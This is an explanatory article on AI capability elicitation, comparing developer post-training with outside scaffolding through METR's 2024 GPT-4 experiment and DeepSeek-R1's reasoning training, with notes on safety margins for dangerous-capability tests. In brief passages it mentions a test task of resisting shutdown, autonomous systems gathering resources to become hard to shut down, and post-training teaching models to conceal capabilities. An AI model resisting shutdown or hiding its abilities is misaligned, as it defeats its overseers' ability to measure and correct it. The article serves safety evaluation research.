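# Developer post-training and outside elicitation: which raises a model's measured capability more, and who should measure danger

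## Why a model's test score depends on who prepared it

An AI model's measured capability is the score it reaches on a set of tasks with a stated amount and kind of preparation. Some of that preparation is training by the developer, the company that builds the model. The rest happens around the test, where someone writes the prompts, connects the tools and decides how many attempts the model gets. Elicitation is work that aims to make a model show the most it can do on a test, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Two teams can report quite different scores for the same model because one put more work into elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation.

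The gap matters most for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research. Both developers and third-party evaluators test for these. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. How much of a model's preparation evaluators can change depends on whether they work for the developer, for a third party or as embedded outsiders.

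### From base model to agent

MiMo-V2.5, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in 2026, is a useful example because Xiaomi published both an early version and the finished one. The *MiMo-V2.5* model card lists five stages of training, on about 48 trillion tokens (word fragments) in all. The model first learns to predict text. Xiaomi then connects image and audio encoders in a short warm-up and trains the model on mixed text, images and sound. This general training produces a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but has had little practice answering requests or carrying out tasks.

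Post-training covers all further training of a base model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Xiaomi fine-tunes on examples of agent work, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The last stage also includes distillation, in which the model learns from several teacher models. After post-training, the model still only produces text. A scaffold is the program around the model that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it take another step. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

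In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested MiMo-V2.5 as an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix, before and after post-training. Because a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they presented each task as a log for it to continue, supplied the first three steps from another model's run, and allowed one hint for each of two common breakdowns. The base model solved 37.7% of the tasks per attempt, compared with 74.0% for the post-trained model in an ordinary scaffold called SWE-agent. Much of the difference came from runs that ended with no change to the code, which made up 35% of the base model's runs and under 2% of the post-trained model's. The gain was smaller for a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which rose from 34.2% to 49.4%.

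The MiMo base model already had some of the skill. Its pass@8, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts, was 59.4%. Qin and colleagues call their before-and-after comparison descriptive because the two versions ran under different protocols, and protocol can change scores greatly. On a sample of 100 tasks, the same base weights scored 14.7% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 42.0% when it was in the looser mixture of headings and tags that the team settled on. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

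Base models are also less raw than the name suggests. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes midtraining, a stage that developers now put between general training and post-training. Recorded agent sessions made up a tenth of NVIDIA's midtraining mixture for its Nemotron models. A model trained by Qin and colleagues improved from about 10% to 27% on SWE-bench Verified during the stage that introduced such records along with longer documents, before post-training began. It is also unclear where Xiaomi's base training ends, because its base model handles 256,000 tokens at once, a length that the model card assigns to the fourth stage. A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, so *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow some of the OLMo and Apertus models step by step. Outsiders usually see only the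 final version of a closed model.

### What an outsider can change

The developer controls every stage of training. Anyone running a test can build a scaffold, but what else an outsider can do depends on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, which roughly mean access to a public interface, a fine-tuning interface and full weights, respectively.

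| Access | What the outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | Write prompts, build a scaffold, connect tools, take many answers and choose among them | Any change to the weights; abilities hidden behind refusals and safety filters |
| Fine-tuning interface (grey-box) | All of that, and train the model on their own data, change how it samples its words, see the probability of each token | Training towards an objective of their own; full view of the internals |
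| Full weights (white-box) | All of that, and train with any objective, read and alter the model's internal states | The developer's data, training methods and computing budget |

Evaluators who test a model before release may get better black-box access than the public does, such as a version without refusal training or the model's unedited reasoning. A developer can also allow white-box work without handing over the weights, through a controlled interface or on its own premises. Evaluators of MiMo-V2.5 do not need such arrangements, because Xiaomi released both versions under a licence that lets anyone train them further.

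Time also limits elicitation. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with the model. They say evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build a scaffold for the specific model or rerun tests that went wrong.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may have used a poor prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

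A little notation shows why this is awkward for safety. Let S(e) be the score a model reaches under elicitation e. A threat model is a stated account of who could cause harm with a model, with what resources and access; let E be all the elicitation open to those people. What matters is the largest S(e) anywhere in E. An evaluator who has tried one method e₀ from E knows that

S(e₀) ≤ max S(e), for e in E.

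To call the model safe against this threat, the evaluator has to show that the right-hand side is below some danger level D, and a low S(e₀) does not show that. Evaluators usually add a safety margin m to the measured score to allow for capability that later enhancement could bring. The requirement becomes S(e₀) + m < D, which works only if m is at least as large as the elicitation gap, and nobody observes that gap directly. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore calls for a large margin whenever a developer argues that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe.

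If evaluators can do everything that people trying to misuse a model can, and more, their best score may set an upper limit on what those attackers could get from it. For example, evaluators might be able to fine-tune a version without refusal training while attackers have only a public interface. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a limit is possible in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Evaluators also lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The advantage helps less against a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates a model's results to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different malicious actors.

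A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model has not memorised the answers, the scoring works, and the test tasks resemble the harmful activity closely enough that success on the tasks is evidence of ability in that activity.

### METR's guidelines for elicitation

METR published guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024. The guidelines aim to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, without the evaluator having to do all of that enhancement first.

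The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, plus the best available scaffold. The scaffold gives the model room to reason step by step, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long to fit in its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the strongest.

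The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures by how easily more work would remove them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would help on practically any task, as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions. A real failure, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix could hurt performance on other tasks. METR's example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it exhausts its token budget. Making the agent check less would help on that task but hurt on tasks that require such care.

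The evaluator does all the tuning on a development set of tasks. There, the evaluator deals with every spurious failure and makes a good-faith attempt to fix the other failures, stopping after addressing all the major types, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. The agent then attempts a separate test set. If a spurious failure occurs there, the evaluator may fix it and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. For tradeoffs, the evaluator can either patch them on the test set too, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning that the tuning has fitted the development tasks in particular.

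The evaluator then writes a report declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. They do not have to rule out that another team would find a large gain within a week by trying a hundred strategies. Ideally, a second team also tries to improve the score significantly, and someone later compares the projected capability with what agents actually achieve.

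METR described all this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation by the procedure or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The procedure also requires more access than many outsiders have, since an evaluator with only a public interface cannot do the fine-tuning in the first step.

Counting spurious failures as successes also means that the score is no longer a strict lower bound, because a repaired run might have failed later anyway. In 2024, METR sorted 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged 78 spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion and resampled those steps until the mistake was gone. Four of the ten succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action, which may itself be fixable. Ten runs are very few, but they suggest that fixing the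 spurious failures, about half of the total, would not turn all of them into successes. METR also reported that, even with this method, it could not confidently put an upper bound on the capabilities of the next models it tried, o1-preview and o1-mini.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p\*, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training computation at which a model without the enhancement would reach p\*.

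Their chain-of-thought example uses Google's PaLM models. Prompting the version with 62 billion parameters to reason step by step raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than moving up to the version with 540 billion did. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, and both versions had trained on 780 billion tokens, so the tokens cancel:

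C′/C ≥ 540/62 ≈ 9.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed scored above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The range of five to twenty times, which AISI still cites, describes an earlier generation of models. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, put little confidence in any single estimate, and found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in more recent models. Their list also includes both techniques an outsider can add, such as prompts and scaffolds, and InstructGPT, which was OpenAI's own post-training. Developers have since built several of these techniques into training, as Xiaomi did with agent work, so adding them to a finished model today partly duplicates its training.

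### Three comparisons

Asking who gets more out of a model, the developer or an outsider, can mean at least three things.

In a 2024 experiment on GPT-4, METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised agent success by 26 percentage points, while METR's own further elicitation added 8. A fair comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes one thing at a time. The 36-point gap between MiMo's base and finished versions does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the scaffold protocol changed along with the weights.

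Comparing developers' scaffolds with outsiders' scaffolds requires holding the model's weights fixed. Singhal and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and in two scaffolds built by AI developers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Without midtraining, the model scored 59.7% in OpenHands, 46.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in Codex. With midtraining, followed by the same fine-tuning, it scored 63.5%, 60.9% and 61.1%. The spread across the three scaffolds shrank from nearly 18 points to under 3, though each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two means little. In another scaffold, Hermes, the midtrained model still lagged at 50.0%. How much the choice of scaffold matters therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

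Comparing a developer's dangerous-capability tests with an outsider's is messier, because the tasks, the version of the model, the time available, the expertise of the staff and the score that counts as alarming can all differ. A developer may report a higher score because it tested a version without refusals, and an outsider may find a danger because it knew of a threat the developer had not thought to test. Even if a developer's training raises a model's capability far more than any outside scaffold does, its test of whether the model can help with a biological weapon could still be weaker than an outsider's if no one on its staff knows which steps are hard.

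## METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, a report on how much post-training and scaffolding had improved agents built on GPT-4. METR ran six GPT-4 agents on the same tasks. OpenAI's post-training advanced from the first agent to the third, while the scaffold stayed nearly the same. The third through sixth agents used the same model with increasingly elaborate scaffolds built by METR. The "enhancements" in the title include both kinds of work, although METR did not change the acting model's weights.

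METR wanted the numbers to help set safety margins. These margins have to allow for further work on the model, both by the developer before its next round of tests and by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the weights. In the example evaluation protocol that METR (2024) released alongside the experiment, the margin depends on the decision being made. For example, a developer has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do if it plans to publish the weights, and for the larger model if it plans a larger training run.

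### Models and scaffolds

METR used three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the version OpenAI first released in March 2023 (gpt-4-0314) and the June 2023 update (gpt-4-0613). It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because a difference in score might not have come from post-training alone. For comparison, METR also used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model.

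The four scaffolds roughly follow METR's progress over the preceding year. The first, "basic", gives the model a short prompt that explains its situation and how to write an action, then runs the commands it writes in Bash (a command line) or Python. The second, "chat", does the same through OpenAI's chat message format and function-calling syntax. The third, "all tools", adds structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, along with adjusted prompts and fixes that make the agent more robust.

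In the last scaffold, the model proposes eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model scores them and picks one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning the same model that proposes the actions, using 8,947 human ratings of actions. METR's contribution therefore included some training, but only of the reward model.

METR ran the base model, the March version and the June version of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold, and the June version in the other three scaffolds as well, for a total of six GPT-4 agents. It added a short demonstration of an agent at work to the base model's prompt. METR also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four scaffolds.

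METR also ran two open-source agents for comparison. One was an August 2023 release of AutoGPT, and the other used the LangChain library to implement ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. METR had to add handling for long outputs and stalled commands to the ReAct agent, which performed very poorly without it. Stronger agents were hard to find because methods such as Reflexion rely on submitting several answers and getting feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

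### The tasks

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. It wrote some and took others from public benchmarks such as GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and GPQA, a set of difficult questions.

| Family | Tasks | Weight | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advent of Code | 9 | 11% | Solve the first half of the programming puzzles for days 1 to 9 of the 2023 contest |
| Game cloning | 3 | 4% | Explore a web service that runs a simple game, then reproduce it |
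| Web server | 6 | 7% | Build a small web service to a specification |
| SadServers | 17 | 7% | Repair a fault on a server |
| Voice cloning | 2 | 2% | Complete two parts of a larger task that uses a speech service to imitate a person's voice |
| Avoiding shutdown | 4 | 5% | Keep a process doing a simple job while another program tries to stop it |
| HackTheBox | 2 | 2% | Solve hacking challenges rated "Very Easy" |
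| Machine learning | 1 | 1% | Fine-tune an image model on pictures of food |
| GAIA | 49 | 20% | Carry out assistant tasks from levels 1 and 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50 | 20% | Answer difficult questions, with web access |
| Fermi estimates | 38 | 15% | Make rough numerical estimates without internet access |
| Black-box optimisation | 14 | 6% | Find an input that makes an unknown function return a high value |

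The weights depend on the number of runs. METR ran each task three times if its family had fewer than ten tasks and once otherwise, for a total of 249 runs per agent. Question answering and reasoning make up about 61% of the weight, and coding and computer systems about 36%. Cybersecurity and AI research, the two categories closest to common lists of dangerous capabilities, together make up less than 4%. METR said that the suite was not a test of dangerous autonomous capabilities and that it gave too much weight to question answering. It hoped that gains on these tasks would still give some indication of gains on dangerous ones.

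METR excluded any candidate task it had used to develop or train its agents. This matters for its own 8-point gain, because a team can easily build a scaffold that improves results only on the tasks it practised on. METR also believed the tasks were absent from the models' pretraining data.

METR gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. It counted the whole prompt again at every step, so a long run used many more tokens than the length of its transcript suggests. The reward-model agents used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the reward model had to read everything too. METR did not tell the agents about the limit, so it could work out afterwards what each would have scored with fewer tokens. Success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens does not explain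 why METR's additions gained so little. An agent designed to use a higher limit might still have kept improving.

### Results

The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5±2% of the weighted tasks. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30±6% in the same basic scaffold, and on 38±6% with all of METR's tools and the reward model. METR reports the two gains as 26 and 8 percentage points, though the rounded scores give 25 for the first. The 26-point gain reflects everything OpenAI did between the base model and the June version, including its changes after the March release.

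The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by repeatedly resampling its tasks. They account for chance variation in which tasks were picked from this mixture. A different set of task families could change the scores by more than these intervals.

METR reported that its own gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 8-point gain would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. The data are compatible with METR having added anything from nothing to twice what it reported. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

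OpenAI's step ends at the 30% score and METR's starts there, so an error in that score overstates one gain and understates the other. If the true figure were 26%, OpenAI's gain would be 21 points and METR's 12. Again assuming independent errors, OpenAI's lead over METR is 18 points, give or take about 14. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's step was larger on these tasks, but poor evidence that it was three times as large.

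METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's most elaborate scaffold. METR's own elicitation added roughly a third as much as that replacement. These comparisons are rough, because METR measured OpenAI's gain in the basic scaffold and the difference between the models in the most elaborate one. METR had also tuned its techniques mainly on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal tuning, the weaker model might have scored higher, which would shrink the difference between the models and make both gains look larger by comparison.

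The two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold did with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily lower a score by accident. An outside tester with a poor scaffold could therefore report a score well below what the model, as trained by its developer, could reach with a better one.

METR firmly concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they test it. It also tentatively concluded that once someone has done this competently, dramatic further gains in capability do not seem easy to get. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and later training for reasoning did produce some.

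A safety margin added to the base model's score in the basic scaffold would have been too low if it were less than 33 points, because METR itself reached 38%. For the June version in the basic scaffold, METR estimates that it closed 8 points of the elicitation gap. The whole gap could be much larger, so 8 points is a poor margin for a developer about to publish a model's weights.

### Points, failures and odds

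Percentage points are only one way to compare a rise from 5% to 30% with a rise from 30% to 38%. Three common measures, based on the success rate before a step (p) and after it (q), give quite different ratios between the two rises.

| Measure | Formula | OpenAI's post-training | METR's additions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | q − p | 26 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Share of remaining failures removed | (q − p)/(1 − p) | 26% | 11% | 2.3 |
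| Change in log-odds | ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] | 2.10 | 0.36 | 5.9 |

The first row uses METR's figure of 26 points, and the other two use the rounded scores. OpenAI's step is larger on every measure, by a factor that ranges from a little over 2 to nearly 6.

Counting points assumes that each additional success is worth the same, whether the model could previously do almost nothing or almost everything. METR's example protocol makes this assumption too. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, averages the success rate at each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total L. A time horizon is a length of task, in skilled-human time, that summarises what an agent can do. The protocol calculates it in hours as

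H = 4^L / 60.

A gain of ten percentage points at any one level adds 0.1 to L, which lengthens the horizon by about 15% (4^0.1 ≈ 1.15), whether the gain is from 0% to 10% or from 70% to 80%. METR conceded that the first gain ought to count for more, but said that a score that allowed for this would be more complex and harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise calls raw percentage points an imperfect measure over some ranges, such as 90% to 95%.

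Another measure is the share of failures removed, meaning the fraction of tasks the model was still getting wrong that the new work fixed. On this measure, the same gain counts for more when a team starts later, because fewer failures are left to fix. It suits an evaluator who goes through failed runs and repairs them, as METR's elicitation guidelines recommend. It also assumes that all of the failures left at the start could be fixed. If half of them were beyond GPT-4 under any elicitation, METR would have fixed a much larger share of the fixable ones.

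Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The base model's odds were 1 to 19. OpenAI's post-training multiplied them by about 8, to 3 to 7, and METR's additions multiplied them by about 1.4. Log-odds are a sensible scale if each equal improvement in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but they are very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. Raising the base model's score from 3% to 7%, the two ends of its confidence interval, lowers OpenAI's log-odds gain from 2.6 to 1.7. The ratio of 5.9 between OpenAI's gain and METR's therefore depends heavily on a few successful runs by the base model.

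The appropriate scale depends on the threat, because METR's 8-point gain, from 30% to 38%, could be trivial for one threat and important for another. Suppose an attacker needs one success and can make ten independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is 40% at 5% per attempt, 97% at 30% and 99% at 38%, so METR's work hardly changes the danger. If a plan instead needs five successes in a row, the chance is about 1 in 3 million at 5%, 0.24% at 30% and 0.79% at 38%, so METR's work more than triples it. These calculations are simplified, because real attempts are not independent and an average of 30% can hide some tasks that the model nearly always solves and others that it never does.

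METR used a similar argument to defend its use of averages. Most tasks in its protocol are routine. An autonomous system would have to do them reliably, dozens of times, to gather resources and become hard to shut down, so it would not get far if it succeeded only ten per cent of the time. For something like building a biological weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts would be enough, METR thought it might instead give the agent ten times the budget and let the agent decide how to divide it.

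### The order of the steps

METR added its tools only after OpenAI had finished post-training. It did not run the base model in its most elaborate scaffold, so the experiment covers only three of the four combinations of post-training and scaffolding.

| | Basic scaffold | All tools and reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | x (not run) |
| June 2023 version | 30% | 38% |

Suppose METR's tools had been added before OpenAI's post-training, and the base model had scored x% with them. METR's gain would then have been x − 5 points and OpenAI's 38 − x. If the base model couldn't use the tools, it would have stayed at 5%, and all 33 points would have been OpenAI's. But the tools might have helped the base model a great deal. For example, a judge that chooses among eight proposals could have rejected many badly formed commands.

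One way to remove the effect of order is to average each side's gain over both orders:

OpenAI: ½[(30 − 5) + (38 − x)]

METR: ½[(38 − 30) + (x − 5)]

METR's contribution would match OpenAI's only if its tools had raised the base model's score to 30, the score that OpenAI's post-training reached with the basic scaffold. That seems unlikely for a model with so little practice at following instructions, although these results don't rule it out.

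The fourth combination, METR's elicitation applied to the base model, would have been hard to test. The chat scaffold relies on function calls, which a base model has no training to make, and METR's method would have required fine-tuning the base model to serve as the judge. METR instead added its elicitation after OpenAI's post-training, as most outsiders must, because they receive a finished model. This order measures what someone can add to a finished model, but a contest between OpenAI and METR would have to test who could get more out of the same base weights.

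### Which way the limitations push

METR gave the base model less attention than any other agent. It spent only a day or two on the prompt and thought better results were likely possible. The estimated 26-point gain from OpenAI's post-training is therefore too high, perhaps by a lot. Prompt format alone can make a large difference, as Qin and colleagues found with MiMo's base model, though GPT-4's much older base model may have had less to gain.

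For the two steps to be equal, the base model would have had to score not 5% but 22% if gains are measured in percentage points, 21% if they are measured by the share of failures removed, and 23% if they are measured in log-odds. A careful prompt would therefore have had to more than quadruple its score. Even then, as METR noted, the work on the prompt would count as elicitation. Some of the gain credited to OpenAI's training would instead be credited to whoever wrote the prompt, but this would not show that a base model needs no preparation.

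The choice of tasks probably inflates both gains. METR looked for tasks whose difficulty would separate these agents. For some families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on some of the tasks and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. A broader suite would include many tasks that every agent fails. If METR had added 195 such tasks with the same total weight as the existing ones, the three scores would have been about 2.5%, 15% and 19%. Both gains in percentage points would have halved, leaving their ratio unchanged. Task selection is therefore a good reason to distrust the absolute gains of 26 and 8 points, but it gives little reason to doubt that the first is larger.

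METR's gain underestimates what outsiders could achieve because METR had limited access to the model. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired output) but not reinforcement learning. The interface probably also adjusted only a small number of parameters. In its collection of evaluation resources, METR judged that someone could likely do significantly better, especially with the weights or a more flexible interface. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open one has the weights.

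METR described its techniques as somewhat idiosyncratic and listed an obvious one it had not used, fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning was available to it, so part of the gap between 8 points and what an outsider could have achieved is due to METR's choices rather than limits on its access.

Under a rule of thumb in METR's protocol, if a team at an AI developer tries for a month and cannot get much more out of a model, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make the same gains easy to get. Compared with such a team's result, METR's evidence from GPT-4 is weaker in that METR was not a developer with full access, but stronger in that the scaffolds reflect about a year of development.

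The tasks' distance from real threats probably skews the comparison in the same direction as limited access. OpenAI had presumably worked hardest on the abilities its customers wanted, and METR suggested that abilities more relevant to threats might be further from that work, leaving more easy improvements. If so, OpenAI's own gain might also have been smaller on such tasks. The ratio of 26 to 8 could be much lower for a dangerous capability that OpenAI had never trained for, but a suite with two beginner-level hacking tasks can't show whether it is.

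METR may have undercounted OpenAI's contribution. It measured the effect of OpenAI's training in a scaffold that reads commands from plain text, and counted the later switch to OpenAI's chat format and function calls among its own improvements. If the June version did better in that format because OpenAI had trained it to use it, some of METR's 8 points should be credited to OpenAI's training. However, most of the limitations suggest that the real difference between the developer and a capable outsider was smaller than the measured gains of 26 and 8 points imply.

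METR's gain also looks modest beside the large gains from single techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, partly because the two measured different things. The survey included some of OpenAI's own post-training, later versions of which are part of the 26 points. Its estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from one mathematics test, while METR averaged over twelve task families that included server repairs and general questions. METR did not convert its gain into training computation, and its comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is too rough to support a conversion.

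### How others have read the result

In a later online debate about whether evaluators underestimate AI models, one participant wrote that OpenAI's post-training had achieved far more than METR's efforts. The participant argued that METR worked hard on its scaffolds but would have gained more by waiting six months for developers to improve their training, so even a much better scaffold would probably not have changed its results drastically. Another participant objected that METR is not in the business of building coding agents, and that its efforts are weak evidence about products from companies that are.

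"Dwarfed" fairly describes the central estimates. The argument about waiting is weaker, because the 26 points are measured from a base model that nobody was using as a product. The relevant comparison would be between two finished versions, such as March and June 2023, but the 26 points also include the original work of turning a text predictor into an assistant. The objection also has some force, because the debate was largely about coding agents and only about 36% of the weight in METR's suite was on coding and computer systems.

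People have also cited the base model's 5% in arguments about hidden capabilities. Evaluators might test the base model too, in case post-training has taught the model to conceal what it can do. METR's result suggests that this test would miss most of what the model could do as an agent. That was a reasonable inference about GPT-4, though it rested on a day or two of prompting. It applies less well to recent base models such as MiMo's, which solved more than a third of its software tasks.

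The first version of *Frontier Lag* (April 2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR for the claim that differences between well-elicited and naive set-ups "dwarf" the differences between successive model versions. The METR document in its reference list is *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which reports the GPT-4 experiment. The note beside that entry is more accurate than the main text, describing the effect of the enhancements as comparable to the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

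Even "comparable" applies only to the 26 points that came from OpenAI's training of the weights. An academic who tests a finished model with a plain prompt already has those points. Such a tester leaves out something closer to METR's contribution of better tools, prompts and selection among answers. In this experiment, that contribution added 8 points, well short of the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim in the main text, at least for this model and these tasks. The error does not affect the audit's counts of which models papers tested and which settings they disclosed, since those come from the papers themselves.

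## Reasoning training: gains that came after the tests

In March 2024, METR tentatively concluded that a competently fine-tuned model's capability is not easy to raise dramatically. Within a year, developers were reporting very large gains from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI published results for its first such model, o1, in September 2024, but kept the base model and training method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its base model and described the training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so outsiders can compare the model before and after that training.

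### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. It gave the model only a short template, with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer.

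At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. A program rewards each answer for reaching the correct result and for following the format. DeepSeek did not use another model to judge the answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge without solving the problem. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

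A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

A is the answer's advantage. Leaving format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. The update makes words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and words in the others less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model keep each change small. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 questions.

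Training raised the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it further, to 86.7%. Anyone with access to the finished model can add this kind of vote, so training and voting resemble the two steps in METR's GPT-4 experiment. Training added 62 points and voting added 9. The difference is much smaller as a share of remaining failures, of which training removed 74% and voting 40%.

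The 15.6% probably understates what the base model could do, for the same reason as METR's 5% for the GPT-4 base model. It comes from a bare template without examples of good answers. Part of the gain also came from longer answers, as the model learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches. When DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, the score jumped. An evaluator who cut answers off early would miss some of the gain.

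DeepSeek then made a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, by separately applying fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same base model. R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while R1-Zero scored 46.6%. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%. R1 did slightly worse on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, with 71.5% against R1-Zero's 75.8%. An early checkpoint of R1, fine-tuned on a small set of conversational examples, scored 59.0% on the AIME. Post-training that makes a model more pleasant to use can therefore lower its score on a particular ability, and an outsider who receives only the final version would not see the higher score.

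### What this does to METR's conclusion

R1-Zero is weaker evidence against METR's claim than the jump from 15.6% to 77.9% suggests. The claim was about models that had already been competently fine-tuned, whereas R1-Zero was trained from a base model. The claim was also about agents, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each attempt takes a long time to check. It reported no huge improvement there over DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary post-trained model. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators.

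Comparisons between two finished models are more relevant. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open post-training, describes how his team raised the average test score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. In both cases, a developer got much more out of roughly the same base model after it had already released a competent version, though neither is a controlled experiment on agents.

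The gains from reasoning training are consistent with METR's statement that dramatic gains did not look easy, since they took millions of scored attempts on a 671-billion-parameter model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, bringing out a base model's potential takes hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. A government or large company that stole a model could have all of these.

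### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

If reasoning training only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, evaluators might be able to predict the gains by sampling the base model many times. If it creates new ability, they would have to do the training themselves or guess.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k scores for large numbers of attempts, k. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

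1 − (1 − p)^k.

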